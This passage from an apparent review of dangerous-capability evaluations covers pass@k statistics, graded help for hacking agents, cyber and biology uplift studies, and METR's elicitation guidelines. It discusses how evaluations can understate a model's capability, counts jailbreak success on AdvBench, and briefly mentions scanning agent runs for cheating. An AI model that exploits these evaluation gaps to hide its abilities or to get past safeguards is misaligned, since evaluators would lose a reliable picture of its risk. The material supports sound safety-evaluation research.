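A more useful calculation asks how large $p$ could be before an unbroken run of failures became surprising. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which $n$ straight failures would have only a 5% chance of happening:

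$$(1-p_{\max})^n = 0.05, \qquad p_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} \text{ for large } n.$$

After five failures, the upper limit on $p$, the chance of success per attempt, is 45%. After a hundred, it is about 3%. A best guess would be lower. The method of Hariri and colleagues, which starts by treating every value of $p$ as equally likely, gives an estimate of $1/(n+2)$ after $n$ failures, or 14% and 1% in these two cases.

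A 3% chance per attempt sounds small, but an actor who made a hundred attempts at that rate would succeed with 95% probability. After seeing $n$ failures, an evaluator cannot exclude (at 95% confidence) a success probability of

$$1-0.05^{m/n}$$

for an actor with $m$ attempts. Getting this below 10% takes about 28 times as many failures as the actor has attempts, and getting it below 1% takes about 300 times as many. Against the actor with $1,000 and a hundred attempts, the evaluator would have to spend about $28,000 on a single task for the first of these assurances and about $300,000 for the second. Repeated failure is affordable evidence about people who get only a few tries. Against patient ones, it soon costs too much.

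Pooling failures across different tasks limits the average success rate more tightly than the rate on any single task. If a model fails all five attempts at each of 100 tasks, the 500 failures put its average success rate below 0.6%. Its success rate on one of those tasks could still be as high as 45%, and an attacker may need only that task.

These limits also account only for bad luck. If the command line is broken or the token limit is too low, a hundred attempts will fail for the same reason as the first. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, stress that $p$ is a property of the whole test setup, so changing the prompt, the token limit or the scorer changes what $p$ measures. Repeating attempts with a flawed setup therefore gives a more precise estimate only for that setup.

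One remedy is to vary the attempts. *Pdb or Not to Be* (2026) extends pass@k to a group of $k$ different agents that make one attempt each. If agent $m$ succeeds with probability $p_m$, at least one succeeds with probability $1-\prod_m(1-p_m)$. If an agent can never solve a task, giving it more attempts doesn't help, but adding one attempt by an agent that solves the task 30% of the time raises the chance of success from 0 to 30%.

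### Forecasting more attempts than anyone made

Attackers may make thousands of attempts at a task that the evaluator could try only ten times. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of forecasting pass@k from small samples and checks the forecasts against existing records of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems. The problems came from programming contests, mathematics competitions and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests where "success" means getting past the model's safeguards.

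The most common method plots pass@k against $k$ on logarithmic scales, fits a straight line and extends it, which assumes a power law. Kazdan and colleagues found that this method often predicted success rates above 100%. All the points on the plot come from the same few attempts, so they are not separate pieces of evidence. The early part of a curve may also have a different slope from the rest. Suppose the share of unsolved tasks after $k$ attempts is $0.9/k + 0.1/k^{0.2}$. It falls from 100% at one attempt to 15% at ten, and a straight line through those two points on logarithmic scales gives 0.4% at a thousand. The formula gives 2.6%, because its second term shrinks more slowly than the first and eventually dominates.

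Some power laws do better. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) used one in which minus the logarithm of pass@k shrinks as a power of $k$, so the predicted pass@k cannot exceed 100%. They fitted it to results for up to 32 attempts by smaller models on HumanEval, a programming benchmark. Its average error on results left out of the fit was 2.8 percentage points.

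Kazdan and colleagues modelled the difficulty of the tasks instead of the shape of the curve. Their Beta-Binomial method assumes that the values of $p$ across tasks follow a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two adjustable parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. After fitting these to the counts of successes, the forecast is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+k)}{B(\alpha,\beta)},$$

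where $B$ is the beta function. The method also directs extra attempts to the tasks with the fewest successes, because at large $k$ the result depends almost entirely on the hardest tasks. It came closer to the 10,000-attempt records than the other methods did. The records can't reveal success rates much below 1 in 10,000, though, and Kazdan and colleagues note that developers serving millions of users need forecasts for far larger $k$.

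Even a good forecast is imprecise when it is based on very few attempts. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) fitted mixtures of Beta distributions to predict the average of pass@1 to pass@60. With ten attempts per task, their typical error was 2.9 points, compared with 5.1 when using the observed success rates. With five attempts at each of 30 contest problems, their 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide. They recommend estimating pass@$k$ by direct counting whenever there are at least $k$ attempts.

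Each of these forecasts assumes something about the tasks that evaluators didn't make enough attempts to observe. Singh and Singh proved that if an evaluator makes $n$ attempts at each task, the counts of successes usually don't determine pass@k for any $k$ above $n$, no matter how many tasks there are.

For example, with one attempt per task, the evaluator learns only the average success rate, say 25.5%. That average could come from the half-easy, half-hard test described earlier, from a test where $p$ is 0.255 for every task, or from a test where the model always solves 25.5% of the tasks and never solves the others. Pass@10 would be 55%, 95% and 25.5%, respectively. Attempting a million more tasks once each would measure the average more precisely but would not distinguish the three cases.

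A second attempt at each task shows how much $p$ varies between tasks. With $n$ attempts per task, we can determine the averages of $p, p^2, \dots, p^n$ over the tasks. The share of tasks still unsolved after $k$ attempts is the average of $(1-p)^k$, which expands into terms up to $p^k$. When $k$ is larger than $n$, the data don't determine all of these averages, so a range of values for this share usually fits equally well. But if, for example, two attempts at the same task always had the same outcome, every $p$ would have to be 0 or 1, and the share would be known exactly for every $k$.

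Singh and Singh measured the size of this range on four of the 10,000-attempt records, which cover two versions of Llama 3, an openly available model. They worked out what an evaluator would observe with 16 or 64 attempts per task and no other sampling error. They then calculated every failure rate at $k=1000$ compatible with those observations.

| Problems and model | Unsolved after 1,000 attempts | Range from 16 attempts | Range from 64 attempts |
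|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 6.7% | 0.09%–16.8% | 6.6%–6.8% |
| MATH, Llama 3 70B | 3.1% | 0.003%–7.6% | 3.1%–3.2% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 70B | 0.21% | 0.21%–0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, Llama 3 70B | 71.3% | 50.3%–77.5% | 71.3% |

With 16 attempts, the ends of the range differ by a factor of 1.5 on CodeContests (programming contests) and more than 2,600 on MATH with the larger model. These factors can mislead a reader who cares about capability, because the larger factor corresponds to the narrower range of pass@1000. On MATH, pass@1000 is between 92.4% and nearly 100%. On CodeContests, it could be anywhere from 22.5% to 49.7%, so the evaluator couldn't say whether the model would solve a quarter of the problems or half.

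The parametric forecasts are fairly accurate by the same standard. Singh and Singh fitted a Beta-Binomial model to the 64-attempt counts, using a version of the records that allows for some chance of success on tasks with no recorded successes. Its forecasts of the failure rate at $k=1000$ were off by about 4 points on CodeContests and by 2 points or less elsewhere. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, it understated the remaining failures by a factor of at least 85 because one task was far harder than the rest. The AI model had solved that task in 13 of 10,000 attempts and every other task in more than a fifth of them. Such an error barely affects the average, but it would matter if the exceptional task were the dangerous one.

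Real tests have a limited number of tasks, which adds ordinary sampling error. For this situation, Singh and Singh offer a certificate that needs no assumption about the shape of the difficulties, although it does treat the tasks as random draws from some population. The evaluator counts the tasks with no success in $n$ attempts and calculates a 95% confidence interval, from $L$ to $U$, for the share of such tasks in the population. The share still unsolved after $k$ attempts then lies, with the same confidence, between

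$$L^{k/n} \quad\text{and}\quad U.$$

The upper end holds because further attempts cannot make a solved task unsolved. The lower end is reached only if all tasks are equally hard, since any variation in difficulty leaves more tasks unsolved.

The certificate gives the evaluator a guaranteed minimum for the model's capability, but it is too wide to give a useful maximum. In simulated tests with 16 attempts per task, the upper ends at $k=1000$ were typically 42%, 28%, 4% and 90% for the four rows of the table, and every lower end was below one in ten million. On the programming contests, pass@1000 could be anywhere from 10% to nearly 100%.

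### Trying again within the same run

An agent can also submit an answer, find that it was wrong and continue from there. Each try then depends on the ones before it, so the formula for pass@k doesn't apply. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions in a run and invited the model, after each one, to refine its answer or try a different approach. In half of the runs, the model learned whether each answer was correct (oracle feedback), while in the others it learned only that its answer had been saved.

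The share of runs with a correct answer rose by 6 to 17 percentage points from the first submission to the last, averaged over the two conditions. The table gives the gain for each condition. Its last two columns separately compare one long run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the tokens.

| Benchmark | Resubmitting without feedback (points) | Resubmitting with oracle feedback (points) | Ten short runs instead of one long run (points) | Total tokens at which ten runs pull ahead |
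|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +5.3 | +7.5 | +2.8 | 9M–10M |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +9.3 | +25.2 | +18.9 | 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench | +8.4 | +12.4 | +6.3 | 5M–10M |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +12.7 | +16.0 | +2.8 | 23M–30M |
| HealthBench | +12.7 | +15.7 | +28.3 | 23,000 |

Oracle feedback made a statistically significant difference to eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. The way the runs ended suggests why it helped so much on the first of these. Without feedback, 98% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam stopped because the model kept repeating the same answer. Told that the answer was wrong, a model had a reason to look for another, and it took about 13 submissions to achieve 90% of the total gain. On FrontierMath and HealthBench, three submissions were enough. (McFadyen and colleagues had removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where a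 series of guesses would eventually include the right letter.)

The oracle helped most on a benchmark where a real user is least likely to have one. McFadyen and colleagues consider oracle feedback most realistic where the answer can be checked outside the model, such as by running a program or verifying a formal proof, and less realistic for open-ended expert questions. A hacker finds out whether an exploit worked, but someone who asks an obscure chemistry question generally can't tell whether the fourth answer is better than the third.

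The results without feedback are also generous because a run counted as a success if any submission was correct, even one the model later abandoned. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. On SWE-Bench Pro the rates didn't change, because models that found a correct repair kept it. A small pilot suggested that a language model asked to pick the best submission could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks, so an actor without an oracle may still get part of the benefit of repeated attempts.

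### One long attempt or several short ones

Splitting a fixed token budget across several runs gives the model fresh starts but leaves fewer tokens for each run. At the largest budgets, ten short runs did better on average than one long run on all five benchmarks. The gain was large on the two question-and-answer tests and small on the three where agents work in a software environment. On those three, splitting helped only once the budget reached millions of tokens, because a run has to get far enough into the task to have any chance of finishing it.

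Splitting a token budget into too many attempts can remove any chance of success. No model finished The Last Ones on fewer than 30 million tokens, so a budget of 100 million would allow three runs above that level, but ten runs of 10 million each would all have failed.

HealthBench shows the opposite danger. Scores plateaued early, which looked like a limit of the model, but ten fresh starts raised the share of questions with a good answer from 50% to 78%. Some of this gain may be grading noise. McFadyen and colleagues compared the grading model with two stronger ones and found large errors that were equally likely to go either way. They argue that such errors cancel out, which is true of an average, but the best of ten answers will often be one that the grader marked too high. The result for Humanity's Last Exam is more secure because the grader accepted only 1 of 2,186 wrong answers, an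 error rate that could add at most about half a percentage point over ten tries.

On every benchmark, newer models gained less from splitting the budget across several runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse with ten runs than with one, though the test had only 12 tasks. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the best split for last year's model is also the best for a new one. The worst-case score is the highest score that any combination of run length and number of runs reaches within the budget, so finding it requires testing several combinations.

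### When one success is enough

A high pass@k indicates danger only if the actor can use the one attempt that worked. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out that the measure was designed for programming, where an evaluator can run each candidate program in isolation to see which passes the tests. The paper argues that an agent operating somebody's computer should be judged on whether it succeeds in a single attempt. It adds that pass@k on an unchanging benchmark equals the success rate of a policy that stores one successful run and replays it blindly. This is a fair criticism of pass@k as a measure of everyday reliability, but an attacker may want to replay a stored success, because an exploit that worked once against a common program may work again on other machines running the same version.

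The first condition is that the actor can recognise a successful answer. Somebody who generates a hundred answers and has to pick one at random will succeed only at the single-attempt rate. If checking is possible but slow, the relevant $k$ is the number of answers the actor can check, which may be much smaller than the number the model can produce. While a program takes seconds to test, a laboratory procedure may take weeks and use up scarce materials, so a thousand candidate procedures could be little more useful than the five that somebody has time to try.

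The actor must also survive the failures. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and each failure ends the campaign with probability $d$, for example because the defenders notice and block the intruder. Even with unlimited attempts, the chance of ever succeeding is only

$$\frac{p}{1-(1-p)(1-d)}.$$

If each attempt has a $p = 1\%$ chance of success and there is no risk of detection, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is 63%, and success is practically certain with enough attempts. If each failure carries a 5% risk of ending the campaign, the chance of ever succeeding falls to 17%. The risk of detection no longer gives this protection when the actor can practise in private. An attacker who has a copy of the target's software can fail thousands of times on their own computer before attacking the real system.

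## What does performance with help reveal?

An attacker who practises on a copy of the target's software can read its documentation, search for reports of known flaws, or ask somebody who knows the system. A model tested alone gets none of this help. If it lacks one necessary fact, it may fail every attempt and score the same as a model that couldn't do any part of the job.

Graded help can tell the two models apart. The evaluator keeps the task fixed, prepares several levels of help, from none to a nearly complete solution, and records the least help with which the model succeeds. If $s(h)$ is the success rate at help level $h$, and $T$ is the rate that counts as passing, the result is

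$$h^{*} = \min\{h : s(h) \ge T\}.$$

In an invented example, two models each make ten attempts, at each level of help, to steal a document from a practice network. The task has eight steps, and the evaluator sets $T$ at 70%.

| Help given (invented example) | Model A succeeds | Model B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| One fact: which folder contains a saved password | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
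| A list of the eight steps, without instructions | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Full instructions for six of the eight steps | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Both models score zero alone, but model A needs only one hint, while model B needs someone else to work out most of the attack. The hint also lets us estimate how often model A would succeed without it. If the network has 50 folders and the model searches one at random in each attempt, its chance of succeeding alone is $\tfrac{1}{50} \times 0.8 = 1.6\%$. It would then have an 85% chance of failing ten times in a row, but an attacker who made a hundred attempts would have an 80% chance of succeeding at least once. If model B had a one-in-ten chance of working out each of its six missing steps, it would succeed alone less than once in a million attempts. These estimates assume that the help supplies only the missing steps and doesn't make the others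 easier.

Partial credit takes less work than graded help to distinguish two failing models, but it measures only how far each model gets on its own. Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, divided ten capture-the-flag challenges into checkpoints and gave agents credit for each one they reached without help. The best of ten moderately priced models reached 35% of the checkpoints on average. An agent that gets stuck at the second checkpoint of ten receives a low mark even if it could have managed the other eight. With graded help, the evaluator can get the agent past the second checkpoint and test whether it can complete the rest.

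### Which help could an attacker supply?

Attackers can get some kinds of help more easily than others. A missing fact may be in a public report, or an insider may know it. A list of subtasks is often available from a textbook or another AI model. Telling the model its next step is harder, because the helper has to follow the work and understand that step better than the model does. A human partner can do all of this and also correct mistakes, but skilled partners are scarce and may refuse to take part in a crime. An evaluator who copies hints from the answer key may be giving help that no attacker could obtain.

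The amount of help an agent gets is a poor guide to how realistic that help is. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,507 flaws found in real software. For each one, an agent must write an input that crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired version. At level 0 the agent gets only the source code. Level 1 adds a short description of the flaw, level 2 adds a record of where the program crashed, and level 3 adds the repair. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 3.5% of the tasks at level 0 and 9.4% at level 1, and did much better at levels 2 and 3.

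*Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) treats level 1 as the most realistic, since a developer investigating a bug has the code and a report but no solution. It describes the extra information at levels 2 and 3 as leaks. But level 3, which adds the patch, can also be realistic for an attacker. Attackers routinely compare a published patch with the old code to find the flaw, then target systems that haven't been patched. The crash record is harder to get unless someone has published it, because producing it requires an input that already triggers the flaw. CyberGym's levels are cumulative, so an agent at level 3 also has the crash record, and its score may overstate what an attacker could do with the patch alone.

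Part of the gain from a description may also come from telling the agent which flaw earns credit. At level 0, the agent may look for any flaw, but it gets credit only for the one on the evaluator's list. Wang and colleagues found that agents sometimes triggered other flaws, including some that nobody had reported before.

*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used graded hints to find where agents get stuck. Its web attack test has 110 flaws in 15 applications. An agent gets only the application's address at level 0, the addresses of the vulnerable pages at level 1, and the type of each flaw at level 2. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, exploited 16.1% of the flaws without hints and 33.0% with them. On simulated company networks, the hints were a map of the network and then its specific weaknesses, and they raised GPT-5.5's success rate from 31.7% to 46.3%.

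The main obstacle on the web tasks was finding the vulnerable page. For one agent, naming the pages raised the success rate by almost 22 percentage points. Without hints, GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws that were two interactions away from the starting page, but only 11% of those six away. The effect of hints matters when judging an attacker, because someone who already uses the application could point the agent to the right page without knowing how to exploit it. Finding the page was not GPT-5.5's only problem, since it failed to exploit two-thirds of the flaws even with hints.

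An attacker may be able to replace some of this help with repeated attempts. Over three unaided attempts, GPT-5.5 exploited 28.2% of the web flaws at least once and completed 43.9% of the network tasks. Both figures are close to its average for a single attempt with hints. Allowing more steps might also replace some of the help, since the agent had only 150 steps for each web application and a hint reduced the number it needed for searching.

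### Increasing the user's involvement

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, proposed a procedure in June 2025 that they call assisted evaluation. It measures the least involvement an agent needs from its user to reach a chosen success threshold $T$. The user can be a person or another AI agent, and takes on more of the work in each round:

1. The agent attempts the tasks alone. If it reaches $T$, it is at level 5, where the user only observes.
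2. If it falls short, the user approves or rejects its actions, as in level 4.
3. If it still falls short, the user also gives advice and feedback (level 3). In later rounds the user shares the work (level 2) and finally directs it, with the agent helping on request (level 1).
4. The user keeps a log throughout, and the evaluator uses it to decide which level the agent needed to reach $T$.

An agent that needs the most help goes through five rounds, which is expensive. Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level of help where the evaluator expects the agent to succeed, then giving less if it passes or more if it fails.

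This sketch is meant to certify how independently an agent operates, which the paper treats as the developer's choice and not as a measure of the agent's ability. The paper also explains why this independence matters for safety. A company's safety framework may treat an agent that can earn money alone as more dangerous than one that can't. But if the second agent needs only a simple approval from its user, the two pose similar risks, since nearly any criminal can give that.

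To measure capability this way, an evaluator would have to record what the helper said as well as the helper's role. A consultant can give away the whole solution in one sentence. Even an approver can convey a lot of information, as oracle feedback does. If a step has ten plausible actions and the approver rejects nine, the approver has in effect chosen the action.

The evaluator would also need several runs at each level. Suppose an agent solves a task 20% of the time whatever help it gets. With one run per level, it has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in the five rounds, and the evaluator may credit the success to the help. Another weakness of starting in the middle is that this shortcut assumes more help never makes an agent worse.

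### Guided agents in 2024

In early tests, help sometimes coincided with lower scores. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on 40 capture-the-flag tasks in two modes. In unguided mode, the agent had to find the flag on its own. In subtask mode, it answered a series of questions leading up to the flag, such as which file contained the login details. Subtasks raised GPT-4o's success rate from 12.5% to 17.5% and Llama 3.1 405B's from 7.5% to 15%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 17.5% to 15%.

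Each task was worth 2.5 points and each model had one attempt, so Claude's decline amounts to a single task and may be due to chance. The step budgets also differed, with 15 steps in total for an unguided agent and up to five per subtask for a guided one. Guided agents could therefore gain from extra steps on tasks with many subtasks, or fail because five steps were too few for a subtask.

The questions also gave away different amounts of information. On one task, GPT-4o failed to identify the file containing a flaw, but the next question named the file, and GPT-4o answered that one correctly. Counting this as one hint would miss that it gave away the answer to the previous question.

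Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues (2024), in *AutoPenBench*, found a much larger effect when a person helped. Their GPT-4o agent solved 21% of 33 hacking tasks alone and 64% with assistance. On the 11 tasks based on publicly known flaws, the rate rose from 9% to 73%. The person gave the agent one subtask at a time and read its report before choosing the next. The person could also point out mistakes and tell the agent to correct them.

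The software also cleared the agent's working memory after every subtask and kept only a short report. Gioacchini and colleagues think this helped too, because there was less irrelevant text to distract the model. The 43-point gain therefore combines the effects of the person's knowledge, the division into smaller jobs and a cleaner memory. An attacker could get the cleaner memory from better software, without a human partner. To separate the effects, an evaluator could clear the memory at the same points while giving the agent no new information.

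These scores are out of date because GPT-4o is far behind current models. But the confounds can occur with any model, so a comparison of help levels should hold the token budget, memory and scaffold constant.

### Help that the model must ask for

In some tests, the model gets help only if it asks. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues removed or obscured three to five necessary details in each of 300 programming and database tasks. One database task, for example, refers to "overcrowded" schools without defining the word. They tested models with no help, with all the missing details supplied at the start, and with a tool for asking questions. The tool answered only questions about the missing details.

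The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Database tasks, all details supplied | Database tasks, model must ask | Software tasks, all details supplied | Software tasks, model must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
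| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The models solved almost nothing without help because Elfeki and colleagues kept only tasks that models could rarely solve without the missing details and could usually solve with them. However skilled a model is, it can't know which definition of "overcrowded" the task's author had in mind, so the unaided score is no evidence about programming ability.

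Of the other two conditions, the one that supplies all the details measures whether the model can do the work. The one in which the model has to ask also measures whether it notices that something is missing and asks the right question. That ability matters to someone who wants to delegate a job without supervising it. An attacker who supervises the agent can supply the missing details without being asked, so a worst-case test should include a condition in which the model gets help it didn't request. Elfeki and colleagues also trained a smaller model to ask better questions, which raised its success rate on tasks outside the training set. An attacker may therefore be able to reduce a model's failures to ask by fine-tuning it.

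### Trials with human novices

In a human uplift trial, the model helps people rather than the other way round. Researchers give some people access to a model and measure how much better they do than people without it. Two trials published in February 2026 tested whether models from mid-2025 helped novices with biology, and their results look very different.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied work done entirely on a computer. Ten people without a science background answered written questions, alternating between access to models and access to only the internet. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer task each and were randomly assigned to do it with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with access could use several models, including OpenAI's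 o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as controls (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is probably an odds ratio, which is how they label its confidence interval. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a ratio nearer 3.5. Assisted novices did better than controls on seven of the eight sets of tasks. They also beat experts without models on three of the four sets with expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

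Yet the models often did better alone. On a molecular biology test, assisted novices scored 0.253 and the best model by itself scored 0.492. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about laboratory research, the scores were 0.422 and 0.605. A novice who had copied the best model's answers would have done much better than the average participant. Zhang, Knight and colleagues suggest that participants relied on the models too little and didn't know how to get the best out of them. Safeguards were probably not the main reason for the gap, since about 90% of participants gave no sign of difficulty getting past them.

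Assisted novices outscored the best model alone on Humanity's Last Exam, 0.278 to 0.211. But a few participants had found questions from that test online, so the researchers stopped collecting data for it early.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether such help carries over to physical work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet alone or with models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Participants worked in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that represent the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Their only human instruction was training in safety and in using models.

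Only 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference could easily be chance. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further through the procedures at 21 of 22 monitored steps.

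The two results are compatible. A model can answer a multiple-choice question by itself, but it can't use a pipette, judge by eye whether cells are healthy, or prevent contamination. Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that many of them needed to see a technique and not just read about it. The models also made mistakes that novices would have trouble noticing, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments.

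The laboratory trial had too few successes to rule out an important effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with models to 6 points better, which would nearly double the success rate.

### Why the average user can understate the best case

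Both trials estimate how much models help an average participant, but the worst case depends on the most capable participants. If 5% of users know how to get an 80% success rate from a model and everybody else gets 10%, the average is 13.5%. That average correctly describes how much a typical novice benefits, but it hides the 80% success rate of the users who determine the worst case.

Some of the laboratory participants used almost no tokens, while one used 1.4 million, and 40% never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. Heavier use didn't predict success at growing cells, so telling people to use the model more may not be enough. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because users, models and the tools around them are improving.

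Evaluators could report the spread of scores as well as the average, and train participants more thoroughly. They could also look at the top scorers, but the highest score in a trial reflects luck as well as skill. A fairer test would pick the best users on one set of tasks and measure them again on another. On computer-based tasks, evaluators should also run the models alone, because any user could copy a model's answer.

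### Subtracting the helper's contribution

An expert partner creates the opposite problem. The pair may succeed because the expert could have done the job without the model, or because the expert corrected every serious mistake the model made. The usual remedy is a control group of similar people who get the same tasks, time and tools but no model. The uplift is then

$$\text{uplift} = s(\text{person with model}) - s(\text{person alone}).$$

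In another invented example, experts succeed 60% of the time with a model and 55% without it, while novices succeed 30% of the time with the model and 2% without. The experts score higher, but the model adds only 5 percentage points to their success rate, compared with 28 for the novices. This increase, the uplift, measures the difference the model makes. To assess the total danger from a particular group, the evaluator needs the group's full success rate with the model, because the harm is the same however much the model contributed.

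A small uplift doesn't show that the model lacks the ability, because its knowledge may overlap with what the person already has. In one virology task in the computer-based trial, both groups of novices received the scientific paper they most needed, and those with models did no better than those without (0.534 versus 0.582). Zhang, Knight and colleagues think that supplying the paper removed much of the need to search, which a model might have helped with. Running the model alone as a third condition would show what it can do without the person, although in that task the models didn't receive the paper.

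The same subtraction works for written hints. If a much weaker model also succeeds with the hint, the hint probably accounts for most of the success. If only the stronger model succeeds with it, the success is better evidence of that model's own ability.

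## How should evaluators search for a model's best performance?

After an evaluator has fixed the tasks, the token budget and the help the model gets, its score still depends on the prompt, tools, scaffold and any further training. These combine in too many ways to try them all, so elicitation is a search. It has a budget of staff time and computing power, a method for choosing what to try next, and a rule for when to stop. How much of the elicitation gap remains depends on how thorough the search was. A score of 20% after an afternoon of trying prompts leaves far more room for improvement than the same score after three months of varied work by specialists.

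### METR's 2024 guidelines

METR wrote an early protocol for the whole search. It aims to estimate what a moderate amount of effort could get from a model, without requiring the evaluator to do all of that work. The evaluator needs a development set of tasks for making improvements and a separate test set for the final score. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Do basic elicitation. Fine-tune the model at least enough that it follows instructions, uses tools and pursues a goal. Give it a command line, room to reason step by step, and a way to handle tasks too long for its context window. If there are several versions of the model or scaffold, use the strongest.
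2. Improve performance on the development set. Find the most important causes of failure, fix them and run the tasks again. The evaluator may stop after removing all spurious failures and dealing with every other major type of failure. If new types keep appearing, dealing with the five biggest causes is enough.
3. Run the test set and sort the failures. For a spurious failure, fix the problem and rerun the task, patch it and let the run continue, or count the run as a success. Leave real failures alone. Treat tradeoffs either as spurious failures or as problems to fix on the development set only.
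4. Look for warning signs, such as failures on easy tasks, which suggest poor elicitation, or a development score far above the test score, which suggests overfitting.
5. Try the whole procedure on a reference model, such as GPT-4, to see whether the result is reasonable.
6. Write a report that explains every failed test run. Declare in it that the team knows of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and that any safety margin is large enough.

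A third party can then read the transcripts and check whether each remaining failure should count. A real failure may count if, for instance, it never appeared on the development set, or if the evaluators tried to fix it there and couldn't.

Telling spurious failures from real ones takes judgement, but METR gives some tests. An attentive person with no expertise in the subject should be able to notice and correct a spurious mistake, and the mistake should recur in the same direction. If a model always underestimates how many tokens a plan will use, the failure is spurious, because one reminder could fix it. If its estimates are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, the failure is real. Similarly, not knowing today's date is a spurious failure, since the evaluator can add the date to every prompt, but not knowing a fact that matters for only one task is a real one.

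To apply the stopping rule, evaluators answer a question from a companion protocol by METR (2024): "could another team rapidly and predictably improve model performance on the test set tasks?" METR accepts that if another team tried a hundred strategies, one of them might produce a large gain within a week. The evaluators' declaration therefore has to cover known methods that would predictably work, but it doesn't have to rule out lucky discoveries. This is a reasonable standard for one small team, but thousands of users experimenting with a released model will together try far more than a hundred strategies.

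### Counting a failure as a success

An evaluator who gives a model credit for a task it failed is deliberately raising the estimate. Suppose a model succeeds in 40 of 100 test runs, and 15 of the 60 failures are spurious. The raw score is 40%, and counting the 15 as successes raises it to 55%. If the evaluator instead fixes the problems that caused the spurious failures and reruns those tasks, and they are no harder than the rest, the model should succeed at about the same rate as in the other 85 runs (40 of 85, or 47%), which would make the overall score about 47%.

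The 55% figure thus overestimates the repaired model's performance by about 8 points. METR allows this because the aim is to avoid missing a dangerous capability, and because evaluators may not have time for repairs. If the model still falls below the level of concern at 55%, the repairs wouldn't have changed the decision. If 55% crosses that level and 47% doesn't, the evaluator has a reason to do the reruns.

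The generous count is still not an upper bound on what the model can do. METR's *Autonomy evals guide* acknowledges that the score may be too low if an easily fixable limitation doesn't appear as a specific failure, and too high if evaluators wrongly label real failures as spurious.

Other rules in the guidelines also favour a higher score. If excluding or rerunning tasks lowers the score significantly, METR treats this as evidence that somebody is gaming the evaluation. Evaluators may exclude a success as memorised only if they have specific evidence, such as a long verbatim quotation from a published solution. Otherwise, a developer that wants a low score could explain away its model's successes one by one.

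### From full protocol to current practice

METR hoped that a small, experienced team could complete the elicitation in about a month, and designed the whole evaluation for a budget of a few million dollars. It had not yet run the full procedure when it published the guidelines, but its later work uses parts of them.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), the scaffold comparison described earlier, includes some of the test-time repairs. The author looked for tasks on which the developers' scaffolds did much worse than METR's and read the transcripts for technical faults. The scoring program had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, so the author rescored them. A language model also scanned every run for cheating, and the author reviewed the runs it flagged.

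The search could have gone further. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more work for a user who didn't exist, which would count as a spurious failure under the 2024 guidelines. The author also thought that small changes to Claude Code, such as a prompt not to give up early, could moderately improve performance.

According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its original time-horizon study and less time on the others. This unequal effort could explain part of any difference between the models' results.

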